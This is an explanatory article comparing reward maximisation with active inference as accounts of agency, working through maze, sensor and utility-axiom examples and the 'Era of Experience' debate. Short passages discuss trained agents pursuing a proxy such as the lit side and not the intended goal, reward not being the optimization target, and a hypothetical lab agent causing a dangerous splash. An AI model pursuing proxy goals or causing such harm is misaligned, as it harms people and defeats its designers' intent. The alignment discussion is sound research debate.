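# Reward maximisation and expected free energy as accounts of agency

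## The question and the ideas it needs

Reward maximisation and the minimisation of expected free energy are two accounts of agency, the capacity of a system to influence its surroundings through the actions it chooses. In the older account, an agent receives a number, the reward, at each step of its interaction with the world and chooses actions to maximise the expected total. This idea is the starting point of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn by trial and error, and is also used in expected utility theory, game theory, control theory and much of economics. The newer account, active inference, grew out of theoretical neuroscience, chiefly the work of Karl Friston and his collaborators at University College London. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of the world and a distribution over the outcomes it prefers. It ranks plans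 by expected free energy, a score that is lower, and therefore better, the more likely a plan is to bring preferred outcomes and to be informative.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) open *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* by asking, "Is there a canonical way to think of agency beyond reward maximisation?" They answer that active inference is one. They note that reinforcement learning practitioners have always supplemented reward with other things, such as curiosity bonuses, and argue that any agent satisfying certain physical assumptions already combines exploration and exploitation in a single objective.

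A reward maximiser has reason to seek information only if it will help collect reward later. In active inference, according to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), information gain is an intrinsic objective, so it counts in a plan's favour whether or not any reward follows. The two accounts also differ over what a goal is. Reinforcement learning represents a goal by assigning numerical rewards to possible outcomes, while active inference represents it as a probability distribution. In active inference, an agent that wants food has a model that gives finding food a high probability before the agent acts.

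Researchers disagree about how deep these differences go. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) equates choosing a preference distribution with designing a reward function, and concludes that the two approaches have more in common than researchers often claim. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) go further in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*. For policies that respond to what the agent observes, they recast minimising expected free energy as a type of decision problem that reinforcement learning theorists already study, in which the objective is a convex function of how often each state and action occurs.

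### A maze with hidden food

A small maze with four cells can illustrate most of the definitions. The agent starts at a junction, with one arm to the left, another to the right and a lamp room behind. One arm holds food and the other is empty, and the food is equally likely to be in either. When the agent enters the lamp room, a lamp lights up on the left or the right, and nine times in ten it is on the same side as the food. Food is worth 1 and each move is worth −0.1. The run ends when the agent enters either arm.

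If the agent could see everything, this would be a Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. In the maze, a state combines the agent's position with the location of the food, which makes eight states. The process is "Markov" because the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. In longer or endless tasks, theorists usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, with γ between 0 and 1. An agent that saw the food would walk straight to it, for a return of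 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The agent in the maze does not see the food, so its problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations and a function giving the probability of each observation in each state. The agent must work with a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given what it has seen and done. The belief starts at 0.5 for each arm. If the lamp lights up on the left, Bayes' rule changes the belief to 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right.

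Moving also changes an agent's beliefs, even when its surroundings look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. An agent that begins with a belief of one third on each non-goal cell, moves east and does not find the goal should now assign 0.1 to the first cell and 0.45 to each of the second and fourth. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, it should assign 0.736 to the fourth cell. A belief computed this way summarises the whole history, so a further record of past actions and observations would not help the agent earn more reward. One can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observable MDP and look for the best policy there.

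In the maze, an agent that picks an arm at random has an expected return of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An agent that visits the lamp room, returns and follows the lamp makes three moves and has an expected return of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A second visit would subtract another 0.2 and raise the chance of food by at most 0.1, so one visit is best. This policy is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected return when the agent plans for how later observations will change its beliefs. It includes a detour to a room without food, although the objective counts only food and the penalty for moving. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the POMDP approach does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does both.

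All of this is planning, because the agent already knows the layout, the costs and the reliability of the lamp, and only has to work out what to do. When an agent lacks such knowledge, it has to learn from experience. Some learning methods build a model of the world and plan with it. Others, called "model-free" methods, estimate the value of each state (the return to expect from there on) directly from trials. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* repeats a common complaint that reinforcement learning has no intrinsic mechanism for exploration, so designers must add one, for instance by making the agent act at random now and then. This is true of many learning algorithms, but not of the planner in the maze, which walks to the lamp for the sake of reward alone. In principle, a learner could do the same by treating every unknown fact about its world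 as another hidden state, but the exact calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

### Surprise, entropy and free energy

Active inference takes its vocabulary from information theory. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log p(o), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An event with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.693 nats (one bit), and an event with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.303 nats. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, so it measures uncertainty. The entropy of the agent's belief about the food is 0.693 nats before the agent sees the lamp and 0.325 nats afterwards.

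The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q − log p over all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities in q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, so the divergence of the belief (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.368 nats, while that of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.511 nats.

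A generative model is a probabilistic model of how hidden states and actions produce observations. For the lamp, it consists of a prior of 0.5 for each arm and a likelihood of 0.9 for a correct signal. Their product is the joint probability p(o, s) of an observation and a state. If the lamp lights up on the left, this is 0.45 for food on the left and 0.05 for food on the right, which add up to p(o) = 0.5.

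Variational free energy compares this model with a belief q(s), which may or may not be the belief that Bayes' rule recommends. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives the standard definition and its most useful rearrangement:

F = E_q[log q(s) − log p(o, s)] = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o)

Here E_q means the average under q. The rearrangement follows from writing p(o, s) as p(s | o) times p(o). Its last term is the surprise of the observation. The divergence before it is the error of the belief, its distance from the correct posterior p(s | o). For an agent that has just seen the lamp light up on the left, the numbers (in nats) are these:

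| Belief that the food is on the left | Error of the belief | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ignores the lamp) | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| 0.90 (Bayes' rule) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 (overconfident) | 0.071 | 0.693 | 0.764 |

Because the error is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise. This bound is useful because surprise is often impossible to compute. Finding p(o) means adding up the joint probability over every hidden state that could have caused the observation, which is easy with two arms but infeasible in a realistic world. Free energy can be computed from the belief and the model alone. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) describes it as a tractable proxy for surprise, and traces its use in models of the brain to algorithms that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues named Helmholtz machines. Free energy in this sense is a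 quantity from information theory, not the thermodynamic quantity of the same name.

An agent can lower its free energy, F, by changing its belief (perception) or by acting to receive observations that are probable under its model. F applies to an observation the agent has already made, so choosing among plans requires another quantity, the expected free energy, which scores future observations.

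The free energy principle is the thesis that any system that persists can be described as minimising free energy, which is a bound on the surprise of its observations. A living thing keeps to a small part of the states it might be in, as a fish stays in water, so the distribution of its states has low entropy. Entropy is the long-run average of surprise, so the creature must on average avoid surprising observations, and keeping free energy low is a feasible way to do this. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call the principle "(almost) tautological" and say that as a mathematical statement it is not falsifiable. However, a specific generative model proposed for a particular creature is falsifiable.

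Supporters of the free energy principle have themselves debated its status. Da Costa, who later worked on its mathematics, recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), that it first struck him as a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations. The principle also overlaps with older ideas about the brain, such as Bayesian inference and predictive coding. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) set out to separate the predictions it shares with these ideas from those unique to it. Evidence that the brain performs something like Bayesian inference is therefore not yet evidence for the free energy principle in particular.

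### How the dispute began

*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) challenged the role of reward by claiming that an agent could learn adaptive behaviour with no need "to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". Its demonstration used the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must park on a hill too steep for its engine. The car can get there only by first backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

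The researchers first built a training world in which extra forces carried the car to the parking place from any position. The agent spent sixteen trials there, unable to act, while random pushes moved the car. It learned how the car moved and came to expect to end up at the parking place. The researchers then removed the extra forces and let the agent act to reduce its free energy. The car no longer moved as the agent expected, so the agent used the engine to produce the expected motion. The car backed away from the goal, climbed the hill and stayed there, even when the researchers added an unexpected wind.

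The result shows that an agent with the right expectations can reach a distant goal without computing a value function. It is weaker evidence that agents can do without reward, because the researchers had to specify where the car should end up, using a probability distribution centred on the parking place. They then tuned the forces in the training world until the car's behaviour approximated that distribution, which solved much of the control problem before the agent had learned anything. Friston and colleagues grant that the desired distribution encodes an implicit cost function in this setting. The experiment also has little bearing on the role of information, because the agent could sense its position and velocity almost exactly.

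They also report the objection they heard most often from friends, that a creature that tries to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay in it. They reply that this works only for a while, because hunger and dehydration are surprising too. But hunger is surprising only under a model in which the creature is normally fed, so the model must already contain much of what others would call the creature's goals.

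Three years later Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, made this explicit. They absorbed cost functions into prior beliefs, so that costly states became surprising ones, and showed that this could reproduce the optimal policy of any MDP. They now presented their framework as one that includes optimal control, rather than as an alternative to it. They objected that explaining behaviour by reward is circular, because optimal behaviour maximises value and value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They argued that prior beliefs avoid this circularity because slower processes, such as learning and natural selection, shape them, but a defender of reward can say the same of rewards. The paper's more distinctive step, which brought information into the dispute alongside goals, was to derive some of those prior beliefs from an imperative to reduce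 uncertainty. They illustrated this with simulated eye movements searching a visual scene.

### Describing, designing and interpreting

The debate often treats three different questions as one.

An objective describes an agent if its formula fits the agent's behaviour, whether or not the formula is written inside the agent. For example, *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* applies both reinforcement learning and active inference models to human choices. Such descriptions are easy to find. Da Costa and colleagues say that any reinforcement learning agent which meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some suitable model and preferences. In the other direction, Friston and colleagues cite the complete class theorem, by which any admissible decision rule (roughly, one for which no other rule does at least as well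 in every case and better in some) is optimal for at least one pairing of prior beliefs and loss function, and often for several. In the maze, a visit to the lamp room fits both an agent that wants only food and one that also values information. An observer could raise the penalty for a move. Above 0.2, the detour is no longer worthwhile for an agent that values food at 1 and nothing else. An agent that still makes it either values information or values food at more than 1, but the observer can't tell which from the choice alone.

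Which objective to build into a machine is an engineering decision. Even if every reward maximiser can be redescribed in terms of free energy, the two objectives may still differ in how easily a designer can state them, how much computation they need and what happens when the designer gets them slightly wrong.

We can also ask which objective best explains the behaviour of a system that has already been trained. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for finding food in mazes where a lamp always lights the side with the food. The trained agent may seek food, or it may simply go to the lit side, and it would behave the same way in those mazes in either case. Knowing what the agent was rewarded for during training therefore doesn't settle which of these it pursues. To find out, one has to put the food on the dark side and watch where the agent goes.

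## What it means to say that an agent maximises reward

Researchers who say that an agent maximises reward may be making a claim about goals, about intelligence or about motives. The claim about goals, known as the reward hypothesis, is that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) signal that the agent receives. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* traces it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004. The hypothesis concerns what rewards can express, so it could be true even if nobody knew how to build an agent that learns from them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among three assumptions that have shaped the field.

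*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. Researchers had often explained each ability by a separate goal, such as parsing sentences for language or segmenting objects for perception. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that this is possible because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complex environment. A squirrel that has to eat all year, for instance, must find nuts, remember where it buried them and keep them from rivals. Reward maximisation could produce the abilities of intelligence even if some goals have no matching reward, because one suitable reward would be enough. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) denies that reward maximisation can explain abilities such as language and perception. It traces the idea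 to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic theory, and argues that the idea overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism.

The claim about motives is that an agent trained on reward comes to want reward. *Two notions of a goal* recounts that the AI researcher Alex Turner rejects this claim and argues that reward is not the optimization target. In many learning algorithms, reward only adjusts the agent, making the actions that led to it more likely. An agent trained this way to fetch food may come to seek food. Given a choice between food without the reward signal and the signal without food, it might well take the food. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of algorithms do optimise for reward. Whether reward is the target depends partly on the algorithm. The planner in the maze ranks plans by expected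 reward, so reward is its target by construction, whereas a trained network need not compute reward at all once training ends. Experiments are needed to find out what such networks pursue in practice.

The free-energy critique mainly challenges the reward hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) contrasts agents that maximise summed reward with agents that maximise the evidence for a "biased" generative model, in which preferred outcomes are probable. If some goals of the second kind match no sum of rewards, the reward hypothesis is false. In Milosevic and colleagues' formulation, such a mismatch could come only from the information term of expected free energy, which is nonlinear in the probabilities of the states. The pragmatic terms are equivalent to a reward. The critique also somewhat weakens the claim about intelligence,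 since practitioners who add curiosity bonuses evidently do not find reward enough in practice. It does not affect the claim about motives, because a network trained to minimise expected free energy could also learn to pursue something else that happened to accompany low scores in training.

### Reward, return, value and utility

One run through the maze shows how reward, return and value differ. Suppose the agent visits the lamp room, goes back to the junction and finds food on the side that the lamp indicated. Its rewards are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, the last being 1 for the food minus 0.1 for the move. The return is the sum of these rewards, 0.7. If the lamp had been wrong, the return would have been −0.3. The value of the starting state under this policy is the average of the two returns, weighted by their probabilities, 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.6.

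In decision theory, a utility is a number attached to a whole outcome, chosen so that a person or agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The return can serve as a utility, but so can other functions of the same run. An owner who cares only whether the agent eats could assign 1 to every run that ends with food and 0 to every other run, and extra visits to the lamp room would then not lower the utility. Only the relative spacing of utilities matters, so doubling them all or adding 5 to each changes no preference.

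### From preferences to rewards

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a single deterministic policy, the hypothesis is trivially true, because a designer can give a reward of +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, 2022). Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), think this definition of a goal is too weak. In a hard problem, such as controlling a robot, the learning algorithm will probably not find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies it might find.

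*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) takes a goal to be a preference ordering over gambles whose outcomes are histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. It starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms of rational preference, from the 1940s. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Independence requires a preference between A and B to stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third gamble C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B.

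Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with fruit and chocolate. Suppose someone likes chocolate best, then an apple, then a banana, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. A biased coin lands heads one time in ten. One bet pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Their expected utilities are 0.95 and 0.92. The gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03 because the fruit matters only a tenth of the time, but the apple bet is still better, as it would be with any coin that can land heads. The same utilities illustrate continuity, since a gamble with a 37.5% chance of chocolate and otherwise a banana is exactly as good as an apple.

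Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks the gambles. Some reasonable-looking goals violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that an agent can violate independence if it maximises one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. For example, a company might want its taxi to earn as much as possible while staying within an energy budget on average. Plan A earns 1 and uses exactly the budget. Plan B earns 3 but exceeds the budget by one unit, so the company prefers A. Staying parked earns nothing and uses one unit less than the budget. If a fair coin decides whether the taxi stays parked or carries out its plan, A earns 0.5 on average, while B earns 1.5 and just meets the budget, so the company now prefers B. A company that put a fixed price on energy instead of a limit would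 never reverse its preference in this way.

If the four axioms hold, they imply a kind of reward function, in which the reward for each new step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. However, computing this reward may require remembering the whole history, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about time, called temporal γ-indifference. It requires every possible step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). They define strength through gambles, so the axiom needs no prior notion of utility. Suppose a diner has an equal chance of a good or a plain dinner, and one of the two would come after an hour's wait. If γ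 is 1 for the wait, the diner doesn't care which dinner it would precede. If γ is 0.9, the difference between the dinners matters nine tenths as much after the wait as it does without it.

In terms of utility, the axiom means that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], where t·A is the history A with t in front. If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, this becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

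where r(t) is the utility of the step t alone. This is the familiar recursion for a discounted return. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount of this kind represent them, and they have formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. The discount may vary from step to step, which makes the result more general than the textbook case of a constant γ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh found likewise that reward alone is sufficient only under a further axiom, additivity, which corresponds to a γ of 1 everywhere. Otherwise the agent also needs a signal that multiplies later rewards.

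The reward hypothesis holds for exactly those goals that obey the axioms, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one axiom or Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal. The completeness axiom, for example, is open to doubt if virtues such as justice and mercy cannot be compared. A weaker objection is that people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal can be rational even if the person pursuing it behaves irrationally.

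### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their central example has two states and two actions, which can be pictured as two rooms, A and B, and two buttons, 1 and 2. The agent alternates between the rooms, and its task is to press a different button in each.

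Let a1 and a2 be the discounted totals that the agent earns in room A from pressing button 1 or button 2 on every visit, and let b1 and b2 be the totals for room B. The acceptable policies are worth a1 + b2 and a2 + b1, and the unacceptable ones are worth a1 + b1 and a2 + b2. Both pairs add up to the same amount, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies worth more than both unacceptable ones. According to Bowling and colleagues, the task breaks the axiom about time, which allows an earlier step to weaken a later preference but not to reverse it. In this task, which button is better in room B depends on the button pressed in room A.

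A similar problem arises on a grid if the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever that is. To test how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small worlds that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the proportion with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establishes that none exists.

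Skalse and Abate identify three families of goals that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. One is multi-objective tasks, in which several rewards matter at once. A single reward can reproduce the ranking of policies in such a task only if that reward is a weighted sum of the originals. Suppose a designer ranks policies by the lower of their scores on two objectives. A policy that scores 1 on both then ranks above one that scores 4 and 0 and another that scores 0 and 4. No pair of positive weights gives this ranking, because the policy that scores 4 on the objective with the larger weight has a higher weighted sum than the policy that scores 1 on both.

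The second family is risk-sensitive tasks. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. A standard way to model this preference is to maximise the expected value of a concave function of the return, such as its square root. The square root is 2.24 for the certain payoff and averages 1.66 for the gamble. But it rises by 1 when the return goes from 0 to 1 and by only 0.24 when the return goes from 4 to 5, so the same step would need a different reward depending on what the agent had already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories alike, the return from one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the return from the other. This rules out the usual risk-averse utility functions.

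Modal tasks depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. For example, a robot might be told to make sure it can always return to its starting point. In a building that the designer knows, a reward can penalise walking through any door that locks behind the robot. In another building the same door may stay open, and the penalty would be a mistake. Skalse and Abate show that for each environment some ordinary reward can express a modal task, but that no single reward does so in all environments unless the task did not really depend on the environment. They also note that specialised reinforcement learning algorithms already exist for some tasks in all three families, so the limits they prove apply to the standard objective and not to learning by trial and error in general.

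### Enlarging the state

Defenders of reward can answer many of these examples by giving the agent, or the reward function, a memory. In the task with the buttons, remembering the last button is enough, with a reward of 1 whenever the next one differs. On the grid, remembering the last direction multiplies the number of states by four. An agent that keeps a running total of its rewards can maximise the expected square root of its return.

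The same answer applies to information gain. An agent with a generative model can calculate how much each observation has changed its beliefs, so a reward that depends on its history, or on the beliefs themselves, can include that change. The nonlinearity that Milosevic and colleagues found concerns rewards attached to states of the world. But if a score is not linear in the probabilities of whole histories, adding memory cannot turn it into an expected reward, because its ranking of gambles will violate the independence axiom.

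Including an agent's history in its state makes learning harder. With two buttons, twenty steps already allow more than a million sequences of presses. An agent that treats each history as a new state never visits a state twice, so it cannot simply average over past visits to learn what works. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. The hypothesis also becomes less informative as the state includes more of the history. If a reward may depend on everything that has happened, the existence of a suitable reward shows little about the goal except that it satisfies the four classical axioms.

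A further difficulty is that a designer who cannot inspect an agent's beliefs cannot reward changes in them, so the agent must compute that reward itself. The reward hypothesis, as Bowling and colleagues formalise it, covers such rewards. They prove their theorem first for rewards that an agent computes from its own observations, and then extend it to rewards that a separate designer supplies. Agent-computed reward is therefore not unique to active inference, though supporters of active inference regard it as a strength of their account. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) emphasises that whether a state is rewarding depends on the agent and not on the environment.

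### The "Era of Experience"

In 2025 Silver and Sutton again argued for basing AI on reward. They argue that systems trained mainly on human text and human judgements cannot go far beyond what people already know, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

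Silver and Sutton propose that rewards should be "grounded", meaning that they measure an action's consequences rather than an expert's prior opinion of it. A person who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, while an expert who only reads the recipe does not. Silver and Sutton concede that pursuing any one such signal does not seem to produce an assistant that users can steer. They therefore suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts. The user's feedback would adjust the network over time. This is a version of the defenders' answer, since the reward can depend on a long history, and it moves much of the difficulty into learning the reward function.

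Some of the replies concern that difficulty. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain which observations should become rewards, or which should prevail when two conflict. Silver and Sutton hope that feedback, such as people's concern about an agent making too many paperclips, would correct a bad reward in time, but they do not guarantee it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make them follow human commands or care about human welfare. The claim about motives matters here because correcting a reward function helps only if the correction changes what the agent pursues, which is more plausible for an agent that never stops learning than for one whose training has ended.

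Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, replies on behalf of active inference. He argues that the proposal shifts the bottleneck from collecting data to designing rewards, because someone has to write all the reward functions. He thinks current systems cannot form and revise their own objectives as circumstances change, and he calls this the "grounded-agency gap". He proposes to close it with agents that minimise expected free energy and use a large language model as their generative model. This is mostly an argument about where goals come from, and it could succeed even if the reward hypothesis were true.

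Wen's main example is a laboratory assistant that is told to complete an enzyme assay efficiently and notices that the mixture has turned acidic. He argues that a reward maximiser might hurry to add concentrated base and cause a dangerous splash. In his illustration, the active inference agent scores three plans by expected free energy: 0.2 for measuring the acidity and then adding base carefully, 0.4 for asking a human, and 0.6 for adding base at once. It chooses the first plan, which has the lowest score.

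The comparison is uneven, because Wen gives the active inference agent a preference for avoiding spills but gives the other agent no reward for avoiding them. Suppose a spill had a reward of −50, adding base without measuring had a 10% chance of causing one, and measuring first had a reward of −1 and removed the risk. A reward maximiser would then measure first too. Someone also has to supply the preference for avoiding spills, and Wen himself suggests setting an agent's preferences to match its users' intentions. He presents the design as a vision, not a working system, and grants that hybrids of active inference and reinforcement learning have not matched pure reinforcement learning on problems as complex as Go or protein folding.

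## Expected free energy, term by term

An active inference agent needs two things to score a plan: a prediction of what will happen if it follows the plan, and a preference about what should happen. The prediction consists of q(s), the probability that the plan leads to the hidden state s, and the likelihood p(o | s), the probability of an observation o in that state. Together they determine q(o), the overall probability of each observation, and q(s | o), the belief the agent would hold after observing o. The preference is a second joint distribution, p̃(o, s), in which the outcomes the agent wants are probable. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, define the expected free energy of a plan, for a single future step, as

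G = E_q[log q(s) − log p̃(o, s)]

Here E_q averages over every state and observation the plan might lead to. The score of a longer plan is usually the sum of the scores of its steps. Agents normally sample plans with probability proportional to e^(−G), so a plan that scores 0.5 nats lower is about 1.65 times as probable.

### Two ways to split the score

The formula is hard to interpret as it stands, so researchers split it into terms. Suppose that the agent's preferences concern observations. Its preference model is then p̃(o)q(s | o), which combines a preferred distribution of observations with the agent's ordinary, unbiased inferences from them. Substituting this into the definition gives

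G = E_q[log q(s) − log p̃(o) − log q(s | o)]

and regrouping the terms gives

G = −E_q[log p̃(o)] − E_q[log q(s | o) − log q(s)]

The first average, E_q[log p̃(o)], is the pragmatic value, which is high when the plan is likely to bring preferred observations. The second is the information gain, the expected KL divergence of the agent's belief after an observation from its belief before it. G is therefore the negative of their sum.

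The other split uses Bayes' rule, by which q(s) / q(s | o) equals q(o) / p(o | s). Replacing one ratio with the other gives

G = E_q[log q(o) − log p(o | s) − log p̃(o)]

and regrouping again gives

G = KL(q(o) ‖ p̃(o)) + E_q[−log p(o | s)]

The KL divergence is the risk, which measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The remaining average is the ambiguity, the expected entropy of the observation given the state. The two splits are exactly equal if the beliefs are exact and risk is taken over observations.

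The terms of the two splits do not match one to one. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. A plan can therefore have no ambiguity and still give the agent no information, for instance if it leads to a clearly marked place that the agent already knows it will reach. The negative of the pragmatic value equals the risk plus the same entropy. Expected free energy is this sum minus the information gain, so the entropy cancels.

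### A good sensor and a poor one

Suppose an agent thinks that two states are equally likely and can take one reading from a sensor that reports one state or the other. It prefers each reading with probability 0.5, so neither reading is better than the other and only the quality of the sensor matters. The scores, in nats, are these:

| Sensor | Minus pragmatic value | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
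|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Right 50% of the time | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Every reading has a preferred probability of 0.5, so the pragmatic value is −0.693 with either sensor. The perfect sensor removes all 0.693 nats of the agent's uncertainty, so G is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. A reading from the 80% sensor leaves the agent with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 0.500 nats. The information gain is therefore 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193, and G is 0.693 − 0.193 = 0.500.

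Splitting expected free energy into risk and ambiguity gives the same totals. With any of the sensors, both readings are equally likely, which matches the agent's preferences, so the risk is zero. The ambiguity is the entropy of the reading given the state, which is 0 for the perfect sensor and 0.500 for the 80% sensor. An agent that chose between these two sensors using a softmax over negative expected free energy would pick the perfect one 62% of the time, even though it has no use for the information afterwards.

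### Preferences over states or over observations

Many presentations of active inference attach preferences to states instead. The preference model is then p(o | s)p̃(s), which combines a preferred distribution of states with the ordinary likelihood. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, use this version, in which

G = KL(q(s) ‖ p̃(s)) + E_q[−log p(o | s)]

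The ambiguity is the same as before, but the risk now compares predicted with preferred states. To compare the two versions, one can let the preferred states determine the preferred observations through the likelihood. The state version is then larger by

E_q[KL(q(s | o) ‖ p̃(s | o))]

where p̃(s | o) is the belief that the observation would justify if states really followed the preferred distribution. This gap is never negative, so the state version is an upper bound on the observation version. The gap vanishes when each observation identifies the state, or when the plan already produces the preferred distribution of states, as it does in the sensor example if the agent also prefers the two states equally. Da Costa and colleagues treat the gap as approximately zero when they exchange one kind of risk for the other.

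The gap can change which plan is best. Suppose a robot can go to a lit room, where its camera always gives a clear image, or a dim room, where the image is equally likely to be clear or blurred. Its owner wants it to be in each room half of the time, so the preferred distribution of images is 75% clear and 25% blurred. One plan always takes the robot to the lit room, and the other gives it an even chance of either room.

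| Plan | Risk over states | Risk over observations | Ambiguity | G, state version | G, observation version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit room for certain | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| Even chance of either room | 0 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

The state version favours the even chance, which is what the owner wanted, and the observation version favours the lit room. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) leaves open whether the two versions lead to different behaviour, and this example shows that the versions can. The paper also states that minimising the upper bound will minimise the observation version, but here the plan with the smaller value of that bound scores higher on the observation version.

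Champion and colleagues mainly ask whether all the formulations in the literature follow from a single definition. They consider four: the two splits above, the state version, and a fourth that subtracts both the entropy of the predicted states and the average of log p̃(o, s). The fourth is the state version in another form. Starting from the observation version, the two splits are equal and the other two are upper bounds, but they found no rigorous justification for starting there. The state version has a published justification, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states at some future time, but starting from it recovers only two of the four formulations.

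Preferences over states and observations may also conflict if a designer specifies both. Champion and colleagues give the example of a sensor that is right 60% of the time and a preference for seeing the first reading 80% of the time. No distribution over the two states can produce that reading more than 60% of the time, so solving for the preferred states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Champion and colleagues call preferences over states the safer choice because they are always consistent with the sensor. But they are harder to use when a neural network has learned the states, because the designer may not know what each state means.

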